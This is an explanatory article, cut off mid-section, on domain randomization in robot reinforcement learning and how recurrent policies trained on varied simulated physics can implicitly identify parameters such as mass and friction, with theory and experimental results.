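# Domain randomization and implicit system identification in trained control policies

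## Robots trained in simulators with varied physics

Domain randomization is a method of training robot controllers in thousands of simulated worlds that differ slightly in physical properties such as the weight of the load, the friction of the floor and the strength of the motors. A controller with memory that is trained this way can behave on a real robot as though it had measured the load or the floor, even if it has no component designed to measure them. Roboticists call this implicit system identification.

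The practice is older than the rise of deep learning. In 2015 Mordatch, Lowrey and Todorov planned a small humanoid robot's movements against several physics models at once, then ran them on the real machine. Neural-network policies made the practice popular from about 2016, for images as well as physics. In *CAD2RL* (2016), Sadeghi and Levine trained a drone for real indoor flight on simulated images with heavily randomized rendering. In *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization* (2017), Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues varied the simulated physics for a robot arm pushing a puck. In *Policy Gradient over History-Dependent Policy Classes for LQR with Domain Randomization* (2026), Fujinami, Lee and colleagues call domain randomization the standard way to encourage robustness in robot policies trained in simulation. In *FADA* (2026), Xie, Sobanbabu and colleagues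 call it standard for humanoid walking and whole-body control.

### Policies and simulators

A control policy is a function that chooses a robot's next motor command from its sensor readings and, sometimes, a memory of earlier moments. In *Rapid Locomotion via Reinforcement Learning*, Margolis, Yang and colleagues (2022) trained one for the MIT Mini Cheetah, a 9 kg four-legged robot. Their policy is a neural network that runs fifty times a second. It receives the angles and speeds of twelve joints, the direction of gravity relative to the body, the velocity requested by a human operator, and a short history of the same readings. It returns a target position for each joint.

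Nobody writes that function by hand. In reinforcement learning the designers write a reward, a number that scores each moment (high for matching the requested speed, lower for wobbling or wasting torque), and an algorithm adjusts the network's weights by trial and error to collect more of it. One attempt is an episode. Its score is the return, the sum of the rewards $r_t$ over the episode, usually with a discount factor $\gamma$ that makes later rewards count for less. Training searches for the policy $\pi$ with the highest expected return:

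$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t r_t\right]$$

A robot that learns by trial and error on hardware falls, breaks parts and progresses very slowly. In a simulator, falls do no damage, and thousands of copies of the robot can run side by side. Margolis and colleagues ran 4,000 at once and collected 400 million time steps, about 92 days of robot experience, in under three hours on a single graphics card.

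### The gap between simulation and reality

Every simulator simplifies the physical world. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025) surveys the sources of the reality gap, the difference between the simulated environment and the real one. Most simulators treat a robot's limbs as perfectly rigid, while real limbs bend and vibrate under load. They reduce the contact between a foot and the floor to a few points with a simplified law of friction. They rarely model the battery, whose voltage drops when the robot accelerates hard, reducing the motors' torque. Even with correct equations, a simulator needs accurate values for friction and inertia, which can be hard to measure and can change with wear.

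Learning tends to make simulator errors more harmful, because the algorithm keeps whatever raises the return, including tricks that work only because of those errors. *HuMBLE* (2026) describes a mild case in which humanoid policies learned to walk with stiff ankles. This caused no trouble in simulation, but on real floors the robot stumbled whenever a foot failed to land at the expected angle. Inaccurate physical parameters also cause problems. According to Muratore, Ramos and colleagues (2021), in *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations*, simulators often understate friction, and a policy trained in one of them may send motor commands too weak to move the real robot.

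Aljalbout and colleagues distinguish the reality gap, meaning the differences between the simulator and the real world, from the performance gap. The performance gap is the absolute difference between a policy's expected return in simulation and on the real robot. The reality gap never closes because no one can build an exact simulator, but the performance gap can close if the policy copes with the differences.

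### Randomizing the physics

Dynamics parameters are the physical quantities that determine how the world responds to an action, such as mass, friction, object size and motor strength. Domain randomization of the dynamics draws new values for these parameters from chosen ranges during training, usually once per episode. For its legged robot, *Remember Where You Walk* (2026) randomizes trunk mass, centre of mass, foot size, joint damping, gravity, ground friction, motor strength and the delay before an action takes effect, and also applies random shoves to the body. *HuMBLE* took a similar approach to the stiff ankles and added random bumps to the simulated ground in the second half of training.

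Randomizing images remains useful for policies that use cameras. In *VLK* (2026), a humanoid policy trained with varied lighting and camera positions walked successfully in 90% of simulated tests that included such changes, compared with 41% when trained without them. But varying the lighting does not compensate for a wrong friction coefficient, and randomizing the dynamics is what affects whether a policy identifies the physics around it.

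Take the puck. The real one that Peng and colleagues used weighed about 0.2 kg. In simulation they drew its mass from the range 0.1 to 0.4 kg, and they varied its friction and damping, the masses of the arm's links, the height of the table and more, 95 quantities in all. Write $\mu$ for one complete draw of these parameters and $\rho$ for the distribution that the designers draw from. The training objective becomes

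$$J_{\mathrm{DR}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\mu \sim \rho}\left[\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t r_t \;\middle|\; \pi, \mu\right]\right]$$

The inner expectation is the ordinary expected return in one world with physics $\mu$, and the outer one averages it over all the worlds in the range. A policy that does very well at 0.2 kg and fails at 0.35 kg now scores worse than one that does decently at both. Muratore and colleagues point out that the distribution $\rho$ can also be read in Bayesian terms, as the designers' uncertainty about the real robot. They trace the underlying idea back to the 1990s, when Jakobi argued that a controller that performs reliably in a suitably noisy simulation will also work in reality, however crude the simulation is.

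Designers usually draw $\mu$ at the start of an episode and hold it fixed until the end. Muratore and colleagues remark that this practice has no rigorous theoretical justification, but they illustrate a practical reason for it with a stack of cubes. If the cubes are resized once, before the episode, the stack can be rebuilt around the new sizes, but resizing them at every step makes them separate or overlap, which creates motion with no physical cause. Holding $\mu$ fixed also means that whatever the first push reveals about the puck's mass is still true at the tenth.

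As *Trajectory-based actuator identification via differentiable simulation* (2026) stresses, the real robot may fall outside the chosen ranges. Widening the ranges reduces this risk, but very broad randomization can slow training and make the policy overly cautious. Some methods therefore set the ranges automatically. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) describes one that starts from calibrated real-world values and expands or shrinks each range according to how well the policy performs at its edges. Researchers call such methods *adaptive* randomization, but "adaptive" refers to the training distribution, and the finished policy may or may not adapt.

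### Hidden states and system identification

A policy without memory maps the current observation to an action, and the same observation always gets the same treatment. A recurrent policy also carries a list of numbers from one moment to the next, its hidden state. At every time step the network computes a new hidden state $z_t$ from the old one, the current observation $s_t$ and the action it has just taken, and then computes the next action $a_t$ from the observation and the hidden state together:

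$$z_t = f(z_{t-1}, s_t, a_{t-1}), \qquad a_t = \pi(s_t, z_t)$$

Peng and colleagues used 128 LSTM (long short-term memory) units for the memory $z_t$. These are recurrent units with learned gates that set how much of each stored number to keep and how much new input to add. The weights in $f$ and $\pi$ stay fixed after training, so only $z_t$ changes on the real robot. If the policy treats a heavy puck differently from a light one after a few pushes, it does so without further learning in the usual sense.

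System identification is the older engineering term for estimating a system's parameters from its observed behaviour. Traditionally, engineers run experiments on the robot, record its motion and fit the parameters to the data. Muratore and colleagues cite work from 1986 that did this for robots by linear regression. In 2017, Yu, Liu and Turk built a controller that makes the estimate while it runs. One network predicts parameters such as mass or a friction coefficient from recent states and actions, and a separate policy network takes those predictions as an extra input. This is *explicit* system identification, because the controller produces an estimate of a named parameter that an engineer can check against a measurement.

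Peng and colleagues objected that someone has to decide in advance which parameters the module should predict, which is hard for a complex system and builds in assumptions about the structure of the physics that may not hold in the real world. They instead trained a recurrent policy, which has a memory, end to end on the pushing task alone. If the arm pushes the puck and it moves less than a light puck would, the next observation records the short movement, which changes the policy's hidden state, and the following push can be harder. This is *implicit* system identification, in which the policy adjusts to the dynamics parameters through its memory and no component has to output their values, such as the puck's mass.

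Some papers use the phrase "implicit system identification" less strictly. Margolis and colleagues apply it to a method in which a "teacher" network compresses the true friction, mass and motor strength into a code of eight numbers, and a second network learns to reproduce that code from the robot's recent history. The identification is implicit in one sense, because the code has no labelled entry for mass. But the second network is trained to match a code derived from the true physics, while a recurrent policy trained only on task reward has no such target.

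### One compromise behaviour, or one that changes

The randomized objective rewards success across the whole range of physics but has no term for estimating the physics. A policy can score well by finding one compromise behaviour that works tolerably everywhere, or by changing its behaviour as it gathers evidence about the world it is in. Control theorists use "robust" in several senses, but here it describes the first kind of policy, and "adaptive" describes the second. A robust policy can still move differently in different worlds because it reacts to what it observes. For example, it will keep pushing a heavy puck that lags behind. Its rule for choosing actions from observations stays the same in every world.

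A policy that uses one compromise behavior across varied physics can perform worse than one that adapts. Margolis and colleagues give the example of ice and grass, where a robot should run differently on each surface even from the same starting position, but a policy that can't tell them apart cannot do so. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a fast gait earns a return of 10 on grass and 0 on ice, where the robot falls, while a careful gait earns 6 on both. If the two surfaces are equally likely, the fast gait averages 5 and the careful one 6, so training favors the careful gait, even for a robot that will only be used on grass. If the policy could always identify the surface, it could run fast on grass and carefully on ice, averaging 8.

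Experiments with real robots support the same conclusion, though not overwhelmingly. *Learning Agile Robotic Locomotion Skills by Imitating Animals* (2020) compared policies that stayed fixed after training with randomization to policies that adapted to their new environment. On the real robot, the fixed policies were prone to falling in fast skills such as pacing and spinning. Across environments with varied dynamics, the adaptive policy for pacing passed a return of 0.6 in 50% of cases, compared with 38% for the fixed policy. The adaptive policies used a learned code for the dynamics instead of a recurrent memory, so the comparison measures the benefit of adapting but does not show whether memory alone would provide it.

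Fujinami and colleagues give an example small enough to check by hand. A single quantity $x$ evolves as $x_{t+1} = a x_t + u_t$, where $u_t$ is the control, and the task is to keep $x$ near zero. The parameter $a$ is either 1.1 or −1.1, and the controller is not told which. Without control, the magnitude of $x$ grows by ten per cent a step, and $x$ keeps its sign if $a = 1.1$ and alternates sign if $a = -1.1$. A memoryless linear rule, $u_t = k x_t$, gives $x_{t+1} = (a + k)x_t$, whose magnitude shrinks only if $a + k$ lies between −1 and 1. This requires a $k$ between −2.1 and −0.1 for $a = 1.1$ and between 0.1 and 2.1 for $a = -1.1$, so no single $k$ works for both.

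A controller that remembers one step can stabilise both systems with the rule $u_t = -0.21\,x_{t-1}$. Apart from random disturbances, $x$ eventually shrinks by a factor of about 0.85 a step in either system, but when $a = -1.1$ it also changes sign each step. The remembered value therefore has the same sign as the current one if $a = 1.1$ and the opposite sign if $a = -1.1$. As a result, the rule acts like $k \approx -0.25$ in the first system and $k \approx +0.25$ in the second, which is the correction each needs, without the controller ever computing $a$.

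Robot training bears on a more general claim, that robustness to perturbation requires an internal model, meaning a part of the controller whose state and dynamics correspond to something outside it. Control theory has a precise version of this claim, the internal model principle. A policy that handles every puck from 0.1 to 0.4 kg with one compromise is no evidence for the claim, at least as regards mass, because nothing inside it has to vary with the mass. An adaptive policy is better evidence. Its weights are fixed, and a light puck and a heavy one can look identical at a given instant, so if the policy then acts differently, its memory must carry some information about the mass. It is less clear whether that information amounts to a model. The controller with one step of memory also carries information about $a$, but it stores only the previous value of $x$, and most people would hesitate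 to call that a model.

Success rates cannot show whether a policy adapts to the physics it encounters or uses one compromise behavior throughout, because either approach may get a puck to its target. Researchers have to check what information the hidden state contains, whether the policy's actions depend on it, and how it got there. If designers trained a network to output the puck's mass, finding the mass in its hidden state shows that this training worked, but it is weak evidence that training for robustness alone would have produced the same estimate.

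## Why unknown physics makes memory worth having

A robot that always worked in the same world could do without memory. The usual model of such a world is a Markov decision process (MDP), in which the next state depends, possibly with some randomness, only on the current state and action. A single MDP always has an optimal policy that depends only on the current state and the number of steps left. How the puck reached its current position doesn't matter, because it has no effect on what happens next.

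Domain randomization removes that guarantee. Each simulated world is still an MDP with its own fixed physical parameters $\mu$, such as mass and friction, but the full state is now the pair $(s_t, \mu)$, and the policy observes only $s_t$. The task is therefore partially observable even with perfect sensors. Peng and colleagues' policy receives 52 numbers at each step, and none of them indicates the mass of a puck at rest.

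*Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2021) models domain randomization as a latent MDP, a partially observable problem in which the agent does not know which MDP was randomly chosen for the episode. The best policy for a latent MDP generally depends on the history of states and actions. Later theoretical work, such as *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization* (2025), uses the same formulation.

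### The belief over parameters

A policy does not have to store the whole history. Write $\beta_t(\mu)$ for the probability that the parameters are $\mu$, given everything observed up to step $t$. This is the belief. At the start it equals the distribution the designers draw from, $\beta_0 = \rho$. After the policy takes action $a_t$ in state $s_t$ and observes $s_{t+1}$, Bayes' rule gives the new belief:

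$$\beta_{t+1}(\mu) = \frac{p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t, \mu)\,\beta_t(\mu)}{\int p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t, \mu')\,\beta_t(\mu')\,d\mu'}$$

The weight of each candidate $\mu$ rises or falls according to how probable the observed outcome is under that $\mu$, and the denominator makes the weights add up to one. Suppose the puck is equally likely to be light or heavy, and the observed slide is three times as likely for a light one. The odds that it is light become 3:1, and a second slide that favors light equally strongly raises them to 9:1.

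The current state and this belief are all that an optimal policy needs. What happens next depends on the past only through $s_t$ and $\mu$, and $\beta_t$ contains everything the past has revealed about $\mu$. *Knowledge is reward* (2021) states the result in the field's terms: the optimal policy is not Markov in the state alone, but becomes Markov once the state includes the belief. The problem with this enlarged state is a Bayes-adaptive MDP, a model that the survey *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016) credits to Duff in 2002. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, gives the equation that its optimal value satisfies. In the notation used here it is

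$$V^*(s, \beta) = \max_a \left( R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, \beta, a)\, V^*(s', \beta') \right), \qquad P(s' \mid s, \beta, a) = \int \beta(\mu)\, p(s' \mid s, a, \mu)\, d\mu$$

where $V^*$ is the highest expected return available from that point, $R$ is the immediate reward and $\beta'$ is the belief after observing $s'$. An action can therefore be good because it earns reward now or because it leads to a belief that allows better actions later. There is no separate bonus for curiosity. Information is worth exactly the extra reward it brings.

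Except in small cases, nobody can solve this equation exactly, because a belief over, for example, Peng's 95 parameters is a function on a 95-dimensional space. *Risk-Averse Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) replaces the belief with the raw history, which works because the history and the starting distribution together determine the belief. A summary of the history also works if it preserves what matters for choosing actions. So a recurrent policy could be optimal even if no part of its hidden state holds the mass in kilograms.

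*Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning using Sample-Based Search* (2012) notes that even the best adaptive policy, which is not told the true model at the start, cannot have higher expected performance than an optimal policy that knows the model. The two perform equally well when, for example, the starting distribution contains only the true model.

### An unknown gain

A one-dimensional example shows what the ignorance costs and how quickly memory can remove it. Let an error $x$ evolve as

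$$x_{t+1} = x_t + b\,u_t$$

where $u_t$ is the control and $b$ is how strongly the control acts, like the strength of a motor. The value of $b$ is 2 or ½ at even odds and stays fixed for the episode. The starting error is random, so a single reading of $x$ does not reveal $b$. The task is to bring $x$ to zero.

A controller that knew $b$ would choose $u = -x/b$ and finish in one step. One that does not know it, and always uses $u = -kx$, multiplies the error by $1 - bk$ at every step. Its expected squared error after one step is

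$$\mathbb{E}[x_1^2] = \frac{x_0^2}{2}\left[(1 - 2k)^2 + \left(1 - \tfrac{k}{2}\right)^2\right]$$

which is smallest at $k = 10/17$. With that gain the error shrinks to −3/17 of its size if $b = 2$, a slight overshoot, and to 12/17 if $b = ½$. After two steps about 3% of the original error remains in the strong world and about 50% in the weak one.

A controller with memory can begin with the same push, because it has no evidence yet. It then computes $b = (x_1 - x_0)/u_0$ and chooses $u_1 = -x_1/b$, which brings $x$ to zero at the second step for either value of $b$. In terms of the belief, the weights start at ½ and ½. The observed $x_1$ is impossible under the wrong value, so one application of Bayes' rule puts all the weight on the right one. The evidence is free here, because the push that reduces the error is also the measurement. (If $x_0$ happened to be exactly zero, the controller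 would not push and would learn nothing, but it would also have nothing to correct.)

However, a controller can also reach zero at the second step without finding out $b$, by using the gain ½ first and then the gain 2. The first push removes the whole error if $b = 2$, and the second removes what is left if $b = ½$. The controller only has to remember which step it is on. After one step it does a little worse, with an average squared error of 28% of the starting value against 26% for the best first gain. With ten possible values of $b$, a schedule of gains needs ten steps to guarantee zero, while a controller that measures $b$ still needs only two.

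| Controller | Error left if b = 2, after steps 1 and 2 | Error left if b = ½, after steps 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed gain 10/17 | −18%, then 3% | 71%, then 50% |
| Gain ½, then gain 2 | 0, then 0 | 75%, then 0 |
| Memory: measure b, then correct | −18%, then 0 | 71%, then 0 |
| Knows b from the start | 0, then 0 | 0, then 0 |

### When identification pays

If the episode lasts only one step, memory is worthless, since no controller can do better than the fixed gain of 10/17 without knowing $b$. Memory is also nearly worthless if $b$ is either 2 or 2.01, because one intermediate gain removes all but about 0.25% of the error in a single step. Identification helps when the best actions differ between parameter values, the episode is long enough to use the knowledge, and gathering the evidence does little harm to performance. If one of these conditions fails badly enough, a fixed behaviour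 is optimal, even for a policy that has memory.

Lange and Sprekeler (2020), in *Learning Not to Learn*, worked out where the line falls in a problem where evidence has a price. Their agent repeatedly chooses between two slot-machine arms, a set-up known as a bandit. One arm always pays 0. The other pays $m$ on average, where $m$ changes from episode to episode and comes from a normal distribution with mean −1 and standard deviation $\sigma_p$. Each payout also has noise of standard deviation $\sigma_l$. The agent has $T$ pulls. If it spends the first $n$ on the uncertain arm and then commits to whichever arm looks better, its expected total is

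$$-n + \mathbb{E}\left[(T - n)\, m \Pr(\hat m > 0)\right]$$

where $\hat m$ is its estimate of $m$. The first term is the price of the evidence and the second is the return on it.

Without noise, one pull reveals $m$ exactly. For $\sigma_p = 1$, knowing $m$ then adds only about 0.083 reward per remaining pull, because the uncertain arm is usually worse and the agent would ignore it anyway. Trying it loses 1 on average, so exploring is better than never trying the arm only if the agent has at least 14 pulls. For $\sigma_p = 0.5$ the worlds are more alike, so knowing $m$ adds only about 0.004 per pull and the agent needs at least 237 pulls. Noise increases the loss from exploring, because a reliable estimate takes more pulls.

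Lange and Sprekeler found a sharp boundary between the region where learning is optimal and the region where ignoring the uncertain arm is optimal, and the learning region grows with $T$. Fixed behaviour can be optimal even where adapting would earn much more reward in the long run, if the agent cannot adapt quickly enough to benefit within its lifetime. They see this as a difficulty for robotics, because engineers want a robot to adapt before it damages itself, which is a reason to train on short horizons, but short horizons favour policies that do not learn at all. A robot that settles on one cautious gait may therefore have found the optimal policy for its training horizon.

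### What theory proves about the optimal policy

Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019) explain in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* how training can make a recurrent policy's behaviour match Bayes' rule without anyone programming the rule into it. Meta-learning means training a system on many tasks so that it learns quickly in a new one. Training a recurrent policy on randomized physics is an example, where the tasks differ in their dynamics parameters.

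Their argument is simplest for prediction. Draw a hidden parameter $\theta$ from a prior distribution, generate a sequence $x_1, x_2, \ldots$ from it, and penalise the predictor at each step by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to what came next. The penalty depends on the sequence and never on $\theta$ directly. Averaged over many draws, then, the predictor faces a mixture of all the possible sources, and the predictor with the lowest average penalty on a mixture is

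$$\pi^*(x_t \mid x_{<t}) = \sum_\theta P(\theta \mid x_{<t})\, P(x_t \mid \theta, x_{<t})$$

The predictor that minimises the average loss weights each possible source's forecast by the probability of that source given the data so far. These probabilities are the belief described earlier, and the minimisation produces the weighting without an explicit step to compute them. For a coin of unknown bias, with every bias equally likely beforehand, the predicted probability of heads after $n_H$ heads and $n_T$ tails is $(n_H + 1)/(n_H + n_T + 2)$, or 2/3 after three heads and one tail. The predictor needs to remember only the two counts.

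The result requires that the network can represent the optimal predictor, with enough memory for the necessary statistics, and that training reaches the minimum on a large sample. Ortega and colleagues add that performance on sequences longer than those in training depends on how well the network generalises. Choosing actions is harder than predicting, because the optimal actions aren't available as training targets and the policy has to improve while it learns to use the evidence. Ortega and colleagues judge this far more challenging than training an agent to imitate experts who know the task.

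Chen and colleagues ask how much return a policy loses in the real world if it is the exact optimum of the randomized objective. They assume that the real world is one of $M$ simulated worlds, and that the robot can get from any state to any other in at most $D$ steps on average. Their measure is the difference in return, over an episode of $H$ steps, between this policy and the best policy for the real world. If any two worlds differ by a clear margin in the outcome of at least one action, the loss grows only with powers of the logarithm of $H$. If some worlds are nearly alike, the loss is at most

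$$O\left(D\sqrt{M^3 H \log(MH)}\right)$$

so the loss per step still shrinks towards zero in long episodes. They also prove that in the worst case no policy can avoid a loss of order $\sqrt{DMH}$.

In their proof, Chen and colleagues compare the optimal policy with one that deliberately tests the informative actions, rules out candidate worlds one after another, and then plays the best policy for the world that remains. Suppose this second policy loses at most $C$ in every world. The optimal policy has the best average performance over all $M$ worlds, so its losses add up to at most $MC$. No loss can be negative, so its loss in any single world is also at most $MC$. The optimal policy is therefore nearly as good as one that identifies the world, but the theorem does not establish whether it identifies the world itself.

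When parameters vary continuously, as friction does, the theory applies only if randomization has a real chance of drawing a world close to the actual one. The bound worsens in proportion as that chance falls, which fits the practical complaint that very wide randomization ranges hurt performance. The theory also assumes that the robot can always get back to any state. Without this assumption, the loss can grow in proportion to $H$, for example when a robot falls while testing the ice and cannot get up.

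Chen and colleagues say that the loss of a policy without memory must grow in proportion to $H$ in the worst case, but they explain this in the text without giving a separate theorem. A two-world example shows why. Suppose moving a lever left turns a lamp on in world A and off in world B, moving it right does the opposite, and each step with the lamp lit gives a reward of 1. A policy that sees the lamp but does not remember its last move will lose about half the possible reward or more in at least one world, however long the episode. A policy that remembers its last move can identify the world after one step.

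These results all concern the policy that maximises average return. By that measure, a certain return of 5 is as good as an even chance of 0 or 10, but most people running an expensive robot would not treat the two as equal. *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (2022) makes this point about agents with memory in general. Bayes-optimal agents are neutral towards risk, and they act in unfamiliar situations as if they knew the probabilities. The paper modifies the training to produce agents that are sensitive to both risk and unknown probabilities, and tests them on small decision problems.

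### What trained networks do

The theorems describe a perfect optimum, which real training falls short of. *RL²* (Duan, Schulman and colleagues, 2016) was an early test of how close training gets. A recurrent network played several episodes in a randomly drawn MDP, keeping its hidden state between episodes and resetting it only when the MDP changed. The network received its past actions and rewards as inputs, and training maximised the total reward over all the episodes. Duan and colleagues argue that if different MDPs call for different strategies, the agent has to act on its belief about which one it is in. A recent review, *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026), likewise describes the Bayes-optimal balance between exploring and exploiting as an implicit goal of this objective. A recurrent policy trained with new physics every episode is close to the special case of one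 episode per MDP. It can do without reward inputs because the way the states change reflects the physics.

On bandit problems, the trained networks came close to hand-designed methods. With 10 arms and 100 pulls, the network earned 83.5 on average, and the Gittins index, which is Bayes-optimal for the infinite-horizon version of the problem, earned 82.8. With 50 arms and 500 pulls, the network earned 438.9, compared with 463.7 for the Gittins index and 249.6 for random choice. On random MDPs with ten states and five actions, the network beat every comparison method over 10 episodes (156.2 against 150.2 for the next best) but lost to the best of them over 100 episodes (1,913.7 against 1,973.9).

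Duan and colleagues then trained the same architecture to copy the choices of the Gittins method on the hard bandit, and the network matched the method's score. So the network could represent the better strategy, but reinforcement learning had failed to find it. The same failure could go unnoticed in robotics, where nobody can compute the optimal policy for comparison.

Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, compared both the behavior and the internal workings of trained networks with those of optimal agents. They trained LSTM networks on each of 14 tasks with known optimal solutions, ten prediction problems and four two-armed bandits, all with episodes of 20 steps. The trained networks behaved almost exactly like the optimal agents. To compare the internal workings, they fitted a function from the network's memory to the statistics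 that the optimal agent tracks (for a bandit, something like the wins and losses on each arm). When they started the optimal agent from the translated state, its outputs closely matched the network's.

Translating the optimal statistics back into the network's memory often failed, and Mikulik and colleagues suspect this is because the networks store more than they need. For coin flips, heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads leave the same counts, so the optimal agent ends in the same state after either, but a network may keep them apart. In many cases, an untrained network's memory also translated into the optimal statistics about as well as a trained network's. Their explanation is that a large random recurrent network tends to give every input history its own state, so the information is there before training. The trained networks differed in that their outputs also matched the optimal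 agent's.

Mikulik and colleagues acknowledge that their problems are small, and that in harder ones the network may be unable to represent the optimum or training may not reach it. Lange and Sprekeler's bandit experiments show that training can miss the optimum even in a tiny problem. Across most of their grid of conditions, LSTM networks explored or did not explore as the theory predicted. In the networks that learned, the hidden state moved to one of two resting points, depending on which arm was better, while in the others it stayed near a single point. But when Lange and Sprekeler trained 1,000 networks that differed only in their random starting weights, in conditions just inside the region where learning is optimal, some explored and others never tried the uncertain arm. Both strategies yield nearly the same reward there, and each is a local peak where training can get stuck, so two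 runs of the same set-up could produce one adaptive policy and one fixed one.

Lange and Sprekeler also trained agents to find rewards in a small grid maze, with a modest reward at a fixed nearby spot and larger ones in places that varied. Agents with short lifetimes went to the nearby reward every time, while agents with longer lifetimes searched for the larger ones. Performance dropped when the test lifetime was shorter or longer than the training lifetime. A robot policy trained on short episodes and then left running for an hour may face the same problem, although they did not test robots.

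*Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tracks the hidden states of policies trained in the style of *RL²* on mazes and simple video games. Once a policy had worked out its current task, its hidden state settled into a closed loop that it retraced in episode after episode, even though the memory was not reset in between. The shape of the loop depended on the task. When Li and colleagues disturbed either the hidden state or the environment, the hidden state returned to its loop, while in untrained networks small disturbances grew. They propose that these loops help explain why recurrent policies generalise well. The results fit a memory that first identifies the task and then holds on to the answer, but the loops could also come from the repetition of the episodes, which Li and colleagues treat as part of the cause. The tasks varied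 in layout and goals, not in mass or friction.

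## Recurrent policies trained end to end

Peng and colleagues trained a policy in simulation to push a puck to a target with a robot arm. At the start of each episode, the simulator draws a target position on the table and a new set of physical parameters. At every step, the policy receives a reward of 0 if the puck is close enough to the target and −1 otherwise. The reward has no term for the puck's weight, so the policy has to learn to handle a heavy puck from the 0 or −1 alone.

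Randomization varies the mass of each arm link from a quarter to four times its default, joint damping from 0.2 to 20 times its default, and the puck's friction coefficient from 0.1 to 5. Most of the 95 randomized values stay fixed for the whole episode, which lasts about four seconds. Sensor noise changes at every step, and so does the duration of each action, which is 40 milliseconds plus a random extra. The average extra is between 1 and 8 milliseconds and stays fixed within an episode, so a policy with memory could in principle infer it, but past observations don't help the policy predict the next value of the noise.

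### How a score for pushing trains a memory

Peng and colleagues used a policy network with two branches that join before the output. One contains the LSTM units and receives only the current state and the previous action. The other has no memory and receives the current state and the target, so earlier events can affect the next action only through the LSTM. They kept the target out of the recurrent branch because it carries no information about the physics.

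A second network exists only during training. This value network, or critic, estimates the return that will follow if the arm takes a given action in a given situation. The simulator holds the true parameters $\mu$, and Peng and colleagues gave them to the critic but not to the policy. Training then shifts the policy's weights $\theta$ in the direction

$$\nabla_\theta \approx \frac{1}{T}\sum_t \left.\frac{\partial Q(s_t, a, y_t, g, \mu)}{\partial a}\right|_{a=\pi(s_t, z_t, g)} \frac{\partial \pi(s_t, z_t, g)}{\partial \theta}$$

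where $Q$ is the critic's estimate, $g$ is the target, $z_t$ is the policy's memory and $y_t$ is the critic's own memory. The first factor measures how a slightly different action would change the expected return in this particular world. The second measures how the weights must change to produce that action.

Suppose the puck and the target are in the same places at some point in two episodes, but the puck is light in one and heavy in the other. The critic rates a push of 1 unit best for the light puck and 3 units best for the heavy one (these numbers are invented). A policy without memory that pushes with 2 units gets a signal to push less from the light episode and more from the heavy one. These signals cancel, so the policy keeps pushing with 2 units.

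In a recurrent policy, the gradients from an episode with a light puck and one with a heavy puck need not cancel. Earlier pushes moved the light puck further, so the hidden state differs a little between the two episodes, and training can make the action depend on that difference. The gradient also flows back through the earlier steps of the LSTM and changes the recurrent weights so that the hidden state retains useful information, such as how far the puck slid, until the later push. Peng and colleagues repeated this kind of update about 8,000 times, on roughly 100 million simulated steps.

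Early in training the puck rarely reaches the target, so nearly every reward is −1 and the policy has little to learn from. Peng and colleagues therefore replayed recorded episodes with the target changed to a position the puck did reach, and recalculated the rewards. Changing the target doesn't change the physics, so the replayed episode is still valid training data for a puck of that weight.

Although the policy is never given the mass, the true mass influences its weights through the critic's evaluation of which push was better. But training never compares anything in the policy with the mass, and the critic is used only in simulation. If a parameter doesn't affect the best push, training gives the memory no reason to track it. By contrast, training a module to output the mass would reward an accurate estimate even if the arm had no use for it.

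### The puck on the real arm

Peng and colleagues did little to calibrate the simulator. When they ran the same joint commands on the simulated and the real arm, the two followed visibly different paths. They then compared four kinds of policy on the real arm, placing the puck and the target at random within a 30 cm square.

| Policy | Success in simulation | Success on the real arm | Real trials |
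|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.91 | 0.89 | 28 |
| No recurrence, but sees the last 8 states and actions | 0.87 | 0.70 | 20 |
| No memory | 0.83 | 0.67 | 12 |
| No memory, trained without randomization | 0.51 | 0.0 | 10 |

Randomization clearly matters here, since the policy trained without it never succeeded on the real arm. The evidence for memory is weaker. A policy with no memory got the puck to its target in two thirds of its trials, so a single compromise behaviour often works in this task. The success rates correspond to 25 successes in 28 trials for the LSTM and 14 in 20 for the policy with a short history. If the two policies were equally good, a gap at least that large would occur about one time in seven, by Fisher's exact test. The difference in simulation is also small, although the LSTM learned faster there.

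The LSTM's advantage, if it is real, may plausibly come from its longer memory. Eight steps cover only about a third of a second, so the policy with a short history loses the evidence from the first push soon after the arm makes it. An LSTM can keep that evidence for the rest of the episode.

Peng and colleagues also trained LSTM policies with one source of variation removed at a time, and tested each on the real arm:

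- With the action timing fixed, success fell from 0.89 to 0.29 (17 trials).
- Without sensor noise it fell to 0.25 (12 trials).
- With the masses of the arm's links fixed it fell to 0.64 (22 trials).
- With the puck's friction fixed it fell to 0.48 (27 trials).

These samples are also small, but the drops for timing and noise are too large to attribute to chance. They don't fit well with the view that randomization works mainly by teaching the policy to identify physics. The sensor noise in this set-up always has the same relative strength, so there is nothing about it to identify, and the policy has to tolerate it. Friction fits that view better, because it stays fixed through an episode and changes how the puck responds to a push.

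Finally, Peng and colleagues taped a packet of crisps under the puck, which lowered the friction and made the contact with the table irregular. The LSTM policy succeeded in 91% of trials, about the same as without the packet. They interpreted this as an ability to adapt to changed contact. That may be right, but a policy that always pushed the same way could give the same result if that way of pushing tolerated the change.

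### Turning a block in a robot hand

A year later, Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues at the AI company OpenAI (2018) used a similar method on a robot that is much harder to control. In *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation*, they trained a policy for the Shadow Dexterous Hand, a five-fingered robot hand with 24 joints. The hand had to turn a block in its palm to one target orientation after another until it dropped the block, spent 80 seconds on one target or reached 50 rotations. The policy was rewarded for turning the block towards the target, gained 5 for each target reached and lost 20 for a drop. The simulation varied the block's size by up to 5% in either direction, the masses of the block and the hand by up to 50% and friction by up to 30%, and kept these values fixed within each episode.

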